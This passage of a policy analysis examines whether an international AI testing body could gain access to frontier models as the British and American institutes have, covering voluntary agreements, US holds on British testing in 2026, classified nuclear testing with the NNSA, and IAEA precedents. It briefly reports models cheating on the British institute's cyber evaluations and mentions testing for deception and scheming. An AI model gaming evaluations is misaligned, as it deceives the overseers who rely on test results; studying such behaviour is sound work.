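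The calculation needs the international body's success rate, which is what we are trying to find out. Reznik shows that a rough guess at the difference is enough, because doubling the best weight reduces accuracy only slightly. Statisticians can also estimate the weight from the data. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a broad class of models, the weight then shrinks towards zero as data accumulate if the old and new data differ at all. But the international body does not exist yet, so it has no data to compare, and for now the weight has to come from a judgement about causes.

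How much the national record tells us about an international body may vary with the task. If the body's staff ran the British institute's free testing software on an open-weight model, they would be doing nearly the same work as national staff, so the national record could apply almost fully. But if they asked an American company for an unreleased model with its safeguards off, the company's answer would depend on the US government, and even twenty successful requests by an American institute would be very weak evidence that the international body would get access.

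## How much of the record depends on jurisdiction and closeness to developers?

Whether an American company agrees to give a testing body an unreleased model can depend on law, politics, or whether the company's engineers trust the testers. Arguments about "jurisdiction" tend to treat these as one thing. Legal power exists where a statute or treaty makes refusal unlawful. A government has informal influence where it can give a company reasons not to refuse even without such a law, because it issues export licences, buys software and may legislate later. Working relationships are the trust and habits that develop between a company's staff and a tester's, and they affect how much the tester learns once it has the model.

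An international body could build working relationships with developers if it hired well, and a treaty might give it legal power. But it would have little informal influence over them, because it would issue no licences and buy almost nothing. If national institutes achieved most of their results through that kind of influence, their record is a poor guide to how an international body would fare.

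### Testing by agreement

The British and American institutes still test models under voluntary agreements, which no law in either country has yet replaced. The oldest American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the cyber risks of new models. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the order promised a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and ruled out a de facto "licensing regime". The review that the White House worked out with companies in August covers only closed models, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) said it was unclear how officials would enforce it.

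The closest the US came to imposing a new duty was on 9 October, when Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This is much less than requiring developers to hand over their models.

British ministers have promised more than they have legislated. On 12 October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The bill protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, and the possible changes concern matters like reporting near misses. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced no power to compel developers to submit models. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain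 in the age of AI* (2026), the minister said "We will legislate wherever necessary", which leaves the government to decide whether legislation is needed.

So the record consists of tests that companies agreed to. It is harder to judge whether they agreed freely, at least in the United States since the summer of 2026. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI did so, Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July the government also had to approve the lists of partners who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cyber models, according to Constantin's *The White House is now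 deciding who gets access* (2026).

The White House called all this voluntary. One official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI received its request about two weeks after the government had shown, through its treatment of Anthropic, what it could do to a company's business.

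### The export order of June 2026

That demonstration was a US Department of Commerce export-control directive. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

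The two models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic sells models of this class in a Fable version for general use and a Mythos version with looser safeguards for approved users in fields such as cyber-defence. The order affected outsiders unequally. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) found that some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not. On 27 June, Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported the first restoration of access, which was for American organisations.

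The strongest legal power here is therefore the US government's power to forbid a company to share a model abroad. The government has no comparable power to make the company share one with American testers. The power to forbid probably still helps the American centre, because the centre's parent department issued the directive. A company that may need a licence from one part of the department has good reason to help another part.

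Government pressure can't explain the whole American record. The first agreements came two years before the directive, and a source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing its new model with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its own. Companies also benefit from the tests, for example by getting an outside opinion on their safeguards. But the American record from mid-2026 onwards comes from a period when refusing the government looked likely to hurt a company, and no international body could create that impression.

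### Britain's home and foreign developers

The British record is more useful here because it covers companies over which Britain has different degrees of legal power. Parliament can legislate directly for Google DeepMind, which is based in London. OpenAI and Anthropic are foreign, so Parliament could regulate what they sell in Britain, but not what they build in California or whom they show it to first.

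The British institute's tests with the most public detail, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, are of foreign companies' models, not those of London-based Google DeepMind. This suggests that home jurisdiction is not what makes British testing work. The evidence is not conclusive, because the institute does not publish everything and may have tested Gemini just as deeply. It does show that a public body can get deep access to frontier models from companies outside its jurisdiction, year after year, with no law requiring them to cooperate. For advocates of an international body, this is the most encouraging evidence in the national record.

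London and Washington both have little influence over Chinese developers. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its full weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability a week after the release, on 23 July. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the results, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to cross, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

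An international body with good staff could have produced the figures for Kimi K3, a freely available Chinese model, but it would have had more trouble comparing them with results from closed American models. The institutes ran the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which normally takes the developer's help. Without access of that kind, the international body would have had to rely on someone else's figures to know how far Kimi K3 was behind the frontier.

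### The hold of September and October 2026

Britain's access to foreign models began to look less secure at the start of September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the model went only to American vetting organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the British institute before a release. The institute could still use Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model with stricter safeguards. But in the fields that matter most for security, it would largely have been testing those safeguards rather than the underlying model.

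Anthropic did not say why. The two obvious explanations were the July testing incident and pressure from the US government. The incident mostly involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and might have made the company hesitate to send the institute another such model. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) points out that the company never linked its decision to the July findings. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, which fits the second explanation better.

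On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg on 25 September.

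A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted US review before the UK AI Security Institute's tests because "they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the practical aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

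A policy covering "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's behaviour. The British institute was testing GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. Perhaps the Americans had already finished testing Astra, or the policy was informal enough for the two companies to understand it differently. Either way, the institute could still handle a dangerous model, which weakens the July incident as an explanation for Anthropic's decision.

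Two features of the request matter for anyone planning an international tester. First, the government issued a formal directive in June but only a request in September, and Anthropic appears to have complied anyway. Second, the request moved Britain back in the queue for testing but did not ban it, though the difference may be small for a pre-deployment tester. The British institute had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and a tester could easily lose that many waiting for someone else's review to finish.

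The hold ended as informally as it had begun. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites the Telegraph in attributing the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. In a statement to Parliament the next day, the minister mentioned a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and talks at the UN General Assembly in New York. The minister also said that the institute was again testing the latest models, and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

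The hold is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between two newspaper reports. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, so Britain went without early access to that company's newest work for longer, about 40 days. Since the reversal, according to the Straits Times report, developers can share models with Britain without running afoul of the administration, but they are not required to.

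Google DeepMind is hard to classify as a home or foreign developer because it is based in London but belongs to an American parent company, which gives the US government influence over it as well. Politico's report named OpenAI and Anthropic, but according to Butcher, the Telegraph's list of companies whose models Britain regained included Google DeepMind. If that is right, the hold extended to a developer based in London, though the Telegraph may simply have listed the institute's usual partners. Either way, Britain can't safely assume that only its own government can restrict Google DeepMind, and by that standard it may have no leading home developer.

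### Other outsiders and the same models

Other organisations asked for access to the same few models in the same months, so we can compare testers with different combinations of legal position, influence and relationships with developers.

| Tester | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR, an American non-profit | Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days, for an evaluation before release |
| British institute | Mythos 5.1 | None before release on 1 September |
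| British institute | GPT-6 Astra | Tested in the week of its release in early September |
| British institute | Mythos 5 | In use by 25 July |
| ENISA, an EU agency | Mythos 5 | In use by 10 September |
| ENISA, an EU agency | GPT-6 Astra | In use by 11 September |

METR evaluates frontier models and has no official powers. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) describes a connection that let its staff read the model's reasoning, the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks how well AI can do AI research. Most of that material came from people at the company rather than from the model, and a right of entry would not automatically provide it. METR worked under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. A public inspectorate might find that condition hard to accept.

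METR and the British institute both had good relationships with Anthropic, and neither could compel it to cooperate. The British institute was larger and had government backing, but METR was based in the United States. A single comparison can't rule out other causes, and METR wanted to measure research ability, while the British institute would probably have wanted to test hacking, which is more sensitive. But the official also gave nationality as the reason for the later request. Weak legal powers are therefore a poor explanation for what happened to Britain in September.

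The European Union has legal powers that Britain lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. But few leading developers are based in the EU, and it had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos 5. The talks took five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and the American export order came during them. The Commission confirmed in September that ENISA had the model, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI Office has examined the model for itself.

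The AI Act did not obviously speed this up, but its enforcement powers were only a few weeks old by then, so this was hardly a fair test of them. A more lasting difficulty is that the Act governs models that companies put on the European market, and a company that offers a model only to selected American organisations has not put it on that market. Legal power of this sort works well when a company wants European customers for a model, but badly for restricted models, which are the kind testers most want to see. The British institute, with no such law, was running Mythos 5 more than six weeks before ENISA is known to have had it. OpenAI's model reached ENISA much faster, within about a week of release, so the developer's attitude also mattered.

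### Can any home state shut out any outsider?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is "a privilege granted by the producing state", which can withdraw it in days and without regard to alliances. They base this on the June order, and the September hold looks like a second case. The hold happened even though Britain is among America's closest allies and had the most experienced foreign testing body and a working relationship with each company. If Washington can do this to Britain with a request, it could do the same to a new international agency, which would have less to offer and fewer allies.

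A more hopeful view is that the hold was a dispute between allies over who goes first, of a kind diplomats often settle, and that Britain regained access within weeks. On this view, a tester should judge its access over years rather than one bad autumn. By February 2024 the institute was already testing models before release, and the forty days without Anthropic's newest models make up about 4% of the time since then.

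That figure makes the record look better than it is, though. Before June 2026 the US government had shown little interest in which foreigners saw American models, so the early years show only how companies behave when their government doesn't mind. The same forty days make up nearly a quarter of the time since the June order. The record looks worse still when measured by releases, because Anthropic launched both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 during the gap, and a tester whose job is to examine models before release can't make up a missed one later. The months since June give a better estimate of what a foreign tester should now expect, but there are very few of them.

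The two views are compatible, because one concerns the closing of access and the other its reopening. The American government's ability to close access is well established, and no ally should assume that it is exempt. But British lobbying restored access, according to the Telegraph, so Woodward and Rogoyski go too far if they mean "without regard to alliances" to cover the reopening too. An international body would be exposed to the same closures, and whether it could get them lifted would depend on how closely it resembled Britain.

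### What an international body would share with Britain

An international technical body made up of American allies would be in a different position from one open to every state, and the United States might or might not join either. The comparison below assumes that the United States stays outside, as it did when 21 governments called for an international technical body in September 2026.

| What Britain had | A body of US allies | A body open to every state |
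|---|---|---|
| The standing of a close ally | Partly, through its members | Little, especially if China belongs |
| Ministers with contacts in Washington | Members' ministers, if they agree on what to ask for | The same, but agreement is harder |
| Skilled staff whose findings companies want | Yes, if it can hire them | Yes, if it can hire them |
| A market it could regulate | Only through its members' laws | Only through its members' laws |
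| A leading developer based on its territory | Only if a member has one | Probably, but perhaps a Chinese one |

The row on skilled staff is the most favourable to an international body. Skilled staff help explain why foreign companies gave Britain their models for two and a half years when no law required it. Companies want to know about weaknesses before criminals do, and they may not much care who reports them. But this interest did not guarantee access in the autumn, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 even though it presumably found British testing as useful in September as it had in July.

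An international body would be weakest in its standing with Washington. The Americans' stated worry was that partners might receive a powerful hacking tool before American systems were secure. Britain could meet that worry because it already shares many secrets with the United States. An agency with staff from dozens of countries would find this harder, and if some of those countries were American rivals, the worry would be reasonable. Such an agency would also face ideological resistance. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the reversal, mentions Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. An intergovernmental body could not plausibly deny being one, as Britain could.

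Having many members might compensate to some extent, because a request from twenty friendly governments, some with large markets and the power to regulate what American companies sell there, could carry more weight than a request from one. But the twenty would first have to agree that access was worth a dispute with Washington, and they would have to agree quickly, because the model would be on sale within weeks. Britain's request took until 11 October even though only one minister was making the case.

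All of this would change if the United States joined. It would then have accepted some form of testing by the body, perhaps under a treaty that fixed who sees a model and when, and withholding a model would break a commitment to the other members. Neither Britain nor the EU has ever had such a commitment from the United States, so their experience in 2026 is evidence about a body that the United States does not join.

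## What do security clearances and defence partnerships add to AI testing?

Even if a treaty gave an international body early access to every American model, its staff would need to know what to ask the models and how to grade the answers. For some weapons, the people with this knowledge work for governments, and the law forbids them to discuss it with anyone who lacks a clearance.

A threat model describes who might misuse an AI model and how. An intelligence agency that has watched real weapons programmes knows where they got stuck, so its testers can concentrate on whether a model would help at those points. Testers without that knowledge may spend weeks on steps that any competent student could manage. Marking the model's answers is even harder, because a fluent answer about a weapon can be wrong or useless, and only someone who knows the right answer can tell. The question itself may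 also be secret, because it can reveal which step matters. Governments therefore also give their testers secure places to work, where they can put secret questions to a model with reduced safeguards without anyone outside seeing the exchange.

### Testing for nuclear risk without secrets

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a serious attempt to test nuclear risk without classified information. Nine specialists in nuclear and radiological weapons questioned a version of the o1 model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. They rated 32 of the 42 conversations low risk and 10 medium. Four conversations got a high rating at first, but other experts lowered it. OpenAI also gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and 87 harder ones on expert and practical knowledge, all written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The model scored 70% on the harder set. OpenAI's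 research agent later scored 74% on the same questions, according to OpenAI's *deep research system card*.

OpenAI concluded that neither system could meaningfully help anyone develop such a weapon. Both times, it said that working without classified information had limited its ability to assess certain steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy. Both systems are long out of date, but testing a newer model the same way would leave the same gap. A score of 70% on questions from unclassified sources gives no information about the steps those questions had to leave out, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't change that.

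A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found the nine specialists, and OpenAI screened them for experience in industry and government. Some may well have learned their skills in secret programmes, so the word "uncleared" may be misleading here. An international body could hire people with similar careers, who would still have to keep their former employers' secrets but could recognise a weak answer.

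Work based on public information can still be classified. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that the US government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute under the Atomic Energy Act. A tester who got a sufficiently good answer about nuclear weapon design from a model could face the same restrictions.

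### The American and British partnerships

The American institute gets most of its classified expertise from other agencies. On 20 November 2024 it announced a taskforce that it would chair, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's participants included the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects secret government networks. The Energy Department brought ten national laboratories. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, among them. By May 2026 more than ten agencies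 were taking part.

Members lend the taskforce specialists and technical facilities, develop tests together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. A measurement agency can therefore borrow a weapons designer instead of employing one. An international body could also borrow specialists from its members, but each member would decide what its specialists could tell colleagues from other countries, and would usually let them say very little about nuclear weapons.

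The developer agreements of May 2026 "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST, and evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through TRAINS. Testing a closed model in such an environment requires the developer's cooperation, since someone has to install the model in the secure facility. The announcement does not say how many of the centre's forty-odd evaluations took place in classified environments. The agreements therefore show what the centre may do, but not how much classified information has contributed to its results.

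A month later, the White House gave part of the job to an intelligence agency. Its executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified process to measure the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to fall under the voluntary scheme for early government access. NIST's director has only a consultative role in designing the process, through the Commerce Department. So some of what people now call American "AI testing" is done by an agency with its own intelligence sources and classified networks, and the civilian centre's record doesn't show how well or badly that agency does it.

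The British institute has similar partners. According to DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*, the institute's staff work closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science organisation, to assess what advanced models can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. When the institute changed its name in February 2025, the UK government announced that the institute would work with the national security community and build on the expertise of the NCSC, the national cyber-defence agency. The institute is also a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which started with £8.22 million of public money. According to Sims, the laboratory's other partners include two universities and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

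AISI argues that state-backed evaluators have a "unique capability" to bring national security information into their tests. That is believable, but the public examples offer only modest support for it. The NCSC helped with the Zero Energy range and with security after the July 2026 incident, but neither job obviously required secret information, and a good private security firm could probably have done much of both.

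### What Anthropic and the nuclear agency each did

The best-documented case of classified AI testing involves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. It began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been in such an environment before. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

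The work began four months before Anthropic signed its first agreement with the American AI institute. The company dealt directly with the weapons agency, so even within one country, this kind of testing did not depend on a national AI institute.

After a year of tests, the two sides built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described its purpose as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes what each side did, and the table below compares this with what uncleared staff could have done.

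| Step | Who did it | Could uncleared staff have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Try to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude | NNSA | In part; they could not judge answers on secret steps |
| Draw up a list of warning signs that was safe to share | NNSA | No |
| Turn the list into a classifier | Anthropic | Yes |
| Write test conversations, starting from NNSA's examples | Anthropic | Yes |
| Check that the classifier had labelled them correctly | NNSA | Only the obvious ones |
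| Run the classifier on real conversations | Anthropic | Yes |

The second step made the rest possible, because the NNSA wrote its list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team. Anthropic doesn't specify the level, so some of its people may have held clearances. But the company also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body, so the engineering can't have been very secret.

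Anthropic found the technology easier than exchanging information with the NNSA. The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other real examples. They instead used more than 300 invented conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the results, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

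In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the conversations about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Those three figures together reveal the mix of the test set. With no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons conversation:

share of errors = share of weapons conversations × share of those missed

0.038 = share of weapons conversations × 0.052

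The share of test conversations that concerned weapons works out to about 73%. If there were 300 conversations in all, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have a nearly one in ten chance of classifying all 80 correctly.

This matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose one nuclear conversation in a thousand is a real attempt at misuse, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 bad ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of real traffic, it flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these conversations as harmless. The classifier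 also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

These figures all measure how well the classifier recognises a conversation about weapons, not whether Claude could help anyone build one, which the secret tests examined. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the project security theatre. The institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* summarises the argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. The Phillips case suggests that this conclusion is hasty, since public information took one student far enough to worry the government. What the NNSA saw in its secure facility would settle the matter, but outsiders have no access to it.

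An international body could copy about half of this project with uncleared staff. A nuclear-armed state would have to supply the list of warning signs and check the labels, and the body's staff could not judge whether that state had left something out. International inspectorates in other fields have found ways to work around secrets they are not allowed to see. The NNSA's list also shows that secret knowledge can be used to produce something useful that is safe to share.

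The arrangement also depended on the US government's goodwill towards Anthropic. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts. The company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, has a section on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear ones, so it doesn't show whether the secret tests continued. A dispute about weapons policy can interrupt safety testing when the same government departments handle both. An international body with no armed forces to supply would at least avoid that kind of dispute.

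### Which tests need secrets?

Nuclear weapons are close to the worst case for an uncleared tester, because governments have kept the important knowledge secret for eighty years. Much AI testing has no comparable problem. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn that the need for clearances "should not be overestimated". They would leave it to public bodies to test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because that could require classified data, extensive access to the model and government specialists. They would pay outside groups to study whether a model helps people use biological information that is already public, since that mainly requires biologists, and to run hacking tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

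The table applies the same reasoning to a wider range of tasks.

| Task | Need for secrets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Both the right answers and the important questions are classified |
| Advanced biological weapons | High | Testers may need classified data to set and mark the test |
| Biological help from public information | Low | Testers need laboratory expertise |
| Attacks on real defence or infrastructure networks | High | The networks' owners keep their weak points secret |
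| Hacking a simulated network | Low to medium | Private experts can build one, though secrets may make it more realistic |
| Reliability of agents | Low | The tester sets the task and can see whether the agent did it |
| Deception by models | Low | The tester designs the situation and knows the truth |
| Measurement methods | Low | The questions are statistical and technical |
| Safety in many languages | Low | Testers need fluent speakers |

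OpenAI's tests of o1 support the split between nuclear and biological work. The company attached its warning about classified information only to the nuclear tests, and the biological tests were far more extensive. It had 46 biology experts compare the model's answers with those of human experts, and used 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity group. However, two of the firms that helped, Gryphon Scientific and Signature Science, specialised in work related to national security. Biological testers seem often able to work without a clearance, but they still need people with experience close to the subject.

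Governments disagree about how much of their cyber testing to make public. The British institute published its Zero Energy results, while the White House classified its own benchmark. Secret information about how hostile states break into networks, or about unrepaired flaws, would presumably make a test more realistic. Outsiders can't check how much it adds, because only the British results are public.

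The evidence for the lower rows comes partly from non-governmental organisations. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points to METR's tests of autonomous replication and to Apollo Research, a London start-up that looks for deceptive and scheming behaviour. Neither has the backing of an intelligence agency. An international body could reasonably hope to match them, and it should do better than most national institutes at testing in different languages, since its members could send native speakers.

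As models become more capable, ordinary tests are also starting to produce dangerous information. In 2024 OpenAI judged that o1 could not enable non-experts to create biological threats. By September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A biologist who tests such a model with its safeguards off may bring only public knowledge to the test and still produce a transcript too dangerous to publish. An international body would therefore need secure premises and rules about who may read what, even if no government ever gave it a secret.

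### What would London and Washington share?

An international organisation could ask the national institutes for their sensitive results instead of producing its own. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes how these two leading institutes should decide what to give the International Network. When information seems worth sharing, the institute would ask whether it includes a company's private information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institute would share the information by default. If either is yes, it would withhold the information from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. It would decide case by case when the answers are unclear.

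Thurnherr uses "no brainers" for the information that is safest to share, which includes lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, software such as Inspect, and definitions of AI incidents. The grey area includes unfinished research, forecasts, detailed test methods, and test results from after a model's release. "High trust" information includes test results from before release, early access to models, and companies' technical secrets and reports of security breaches.

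The proposal is cautious about sharing between institutes because a developer whose secrets leaked through the network might stop giving them access. Leaks could also do direct harm. A criminal could use a tester's method for drawing a dangerous skill out of a model, and even a bare result can show a hostile group which line of work is promising. Thurnherr adds that sharing even harmless material carries risks. Preparing information for others takes staff time, an institute that has announced a research plan may find it harder to change it, and if every institute adopts the same methods, nobody may notice a shared mistake.

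Shared methods would also save other institutes from repeating work, give companies fewer conflicting demands to meet, and give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Most of what the two institutes have shared since then fits the first group, such as the British software and the network's guidance on best practice. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 fits Thurnherr's exception for trusted allies. But the American hold on British testing in autumn 2026 shows that even a close ally can temporarily fall outside the "high trust" circle.

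Under this arrangement, an international body would get plenty of help with how to test but would hear about a dangerous model only after release, which is too late for an open-weight model. Thurnherr was considering what serves Britain and America, not what other countries need. The proposal's categories are also broad, as Thurnherr acknowledges, and finer ones might let institutes share more. The NNSA's list of warning signs came from top secret work, yet the agency found a version it could share with a company. Institutes could try to do the same with test results, for example by telling the network that an upcoming model had crossed an agreed danger level without explaining how they knew.

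### What secrecy costs

A bare warning of that kind is useful only to people who trust whoever issues it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's industry department (ISED) for other members of the network, advises evaluators to give enough information for results to be "understood, trusted, and used responsibly". A classified test can't meet that standard for anyone without a clearance.

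The American framework of August 2026 is the most extreme case so far. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, objects that the government would not publish the criteria, the companies covered or the partners who get early access. Outsiders could suspect favouritism if a model passed or a political grudge if it failed. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally wary of regulation, but someone who wanted stricter rules could make the same complaint. Londoño accepts that details useful to an attacker should stay secret and asks for narrow restrictions instead of a blanket one. This seems right, and the British institute's report on Zero Energy shows that it is practical, because the institute published its results, including a setup error, even though the NCSC had been involved.

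Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Models may cheat on a classified benchmark just as they did on the British institute's cyber evaluations, but far fewer people are allowed to look for the cheating.

Defence partnerships can make a tester less trusted even when it publishes its results. When the British institute was renamed, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treated the institute's work with the defence laboratory as a sign of government interest in using frontier AI for defence. A defence laboratory that helps find out whether a model is dangerous also learns how its own side could use the model. A Chinese developer asked to hand over an unreleased model would object to that, though Britain's allies may not.

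CEPA reports that governments around the world don't want to depend on classified American assessments. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, told CEPA that its partnership with Washington was "very robust" because both countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. Bradley could also imagine a warning going to China about a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Officials in Beijing would want to see the evidence before they acted, but the testers would not be free to show them evidence from a classified test.

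## How have international bodies worked with secrets they were not cleared to hold?

International organisations have worked for decades on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and war crimes, where many of the important facts are secret, and some have done it well. Their experience counts against the strongest claim about clearances, that an intergovernmental body without them must fail. Long before AI testers did, arms inspectors faced the problem that a government warned about a secret matter wants to see the evidence, which the owner of the secret does not want to show.

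### North Korea's nuclear waste

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect only in April 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from making it, and the two did not match. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council that they were like two gloves from different pairs (IAEA, 1993). The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and had not declared all of it, but they could not show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

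Finding the missing waste would help to answer that, but the agency needed outside help to find it. A government that Blix called only "a third party" told the agency about suspicious sites. Two officials visited one of them in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building with military equipment in it. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed workers covering a second location with earth and planting trees on it. The layout was very similar to that of a waste store near Baghdad that the agency knew from its work in Iraq.

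Nobody could buy such pictures at the time. One contributor to PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections by former IAEA staff, says that intelligence agencies controlled the imagery. Yet in February 1993 the IAEA showed it to its Board of Governors, a group of member states, in a closed session. The Board called on North Korea, without a vote, to admit inspectors to the two sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council.

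The IAEA was only half successful, because it did not get its samples from the two sites. But it had turned secret information into a finding that governments with no access to the original files were willing to act on. It could do so partly because its own laboratory work had already shown that something was missing. Without that evidence, the pictures would have been only an accusation from a government with a stake in the matter. The inspectors also visited another site that September, decided it was not nuclear, and dropped it.

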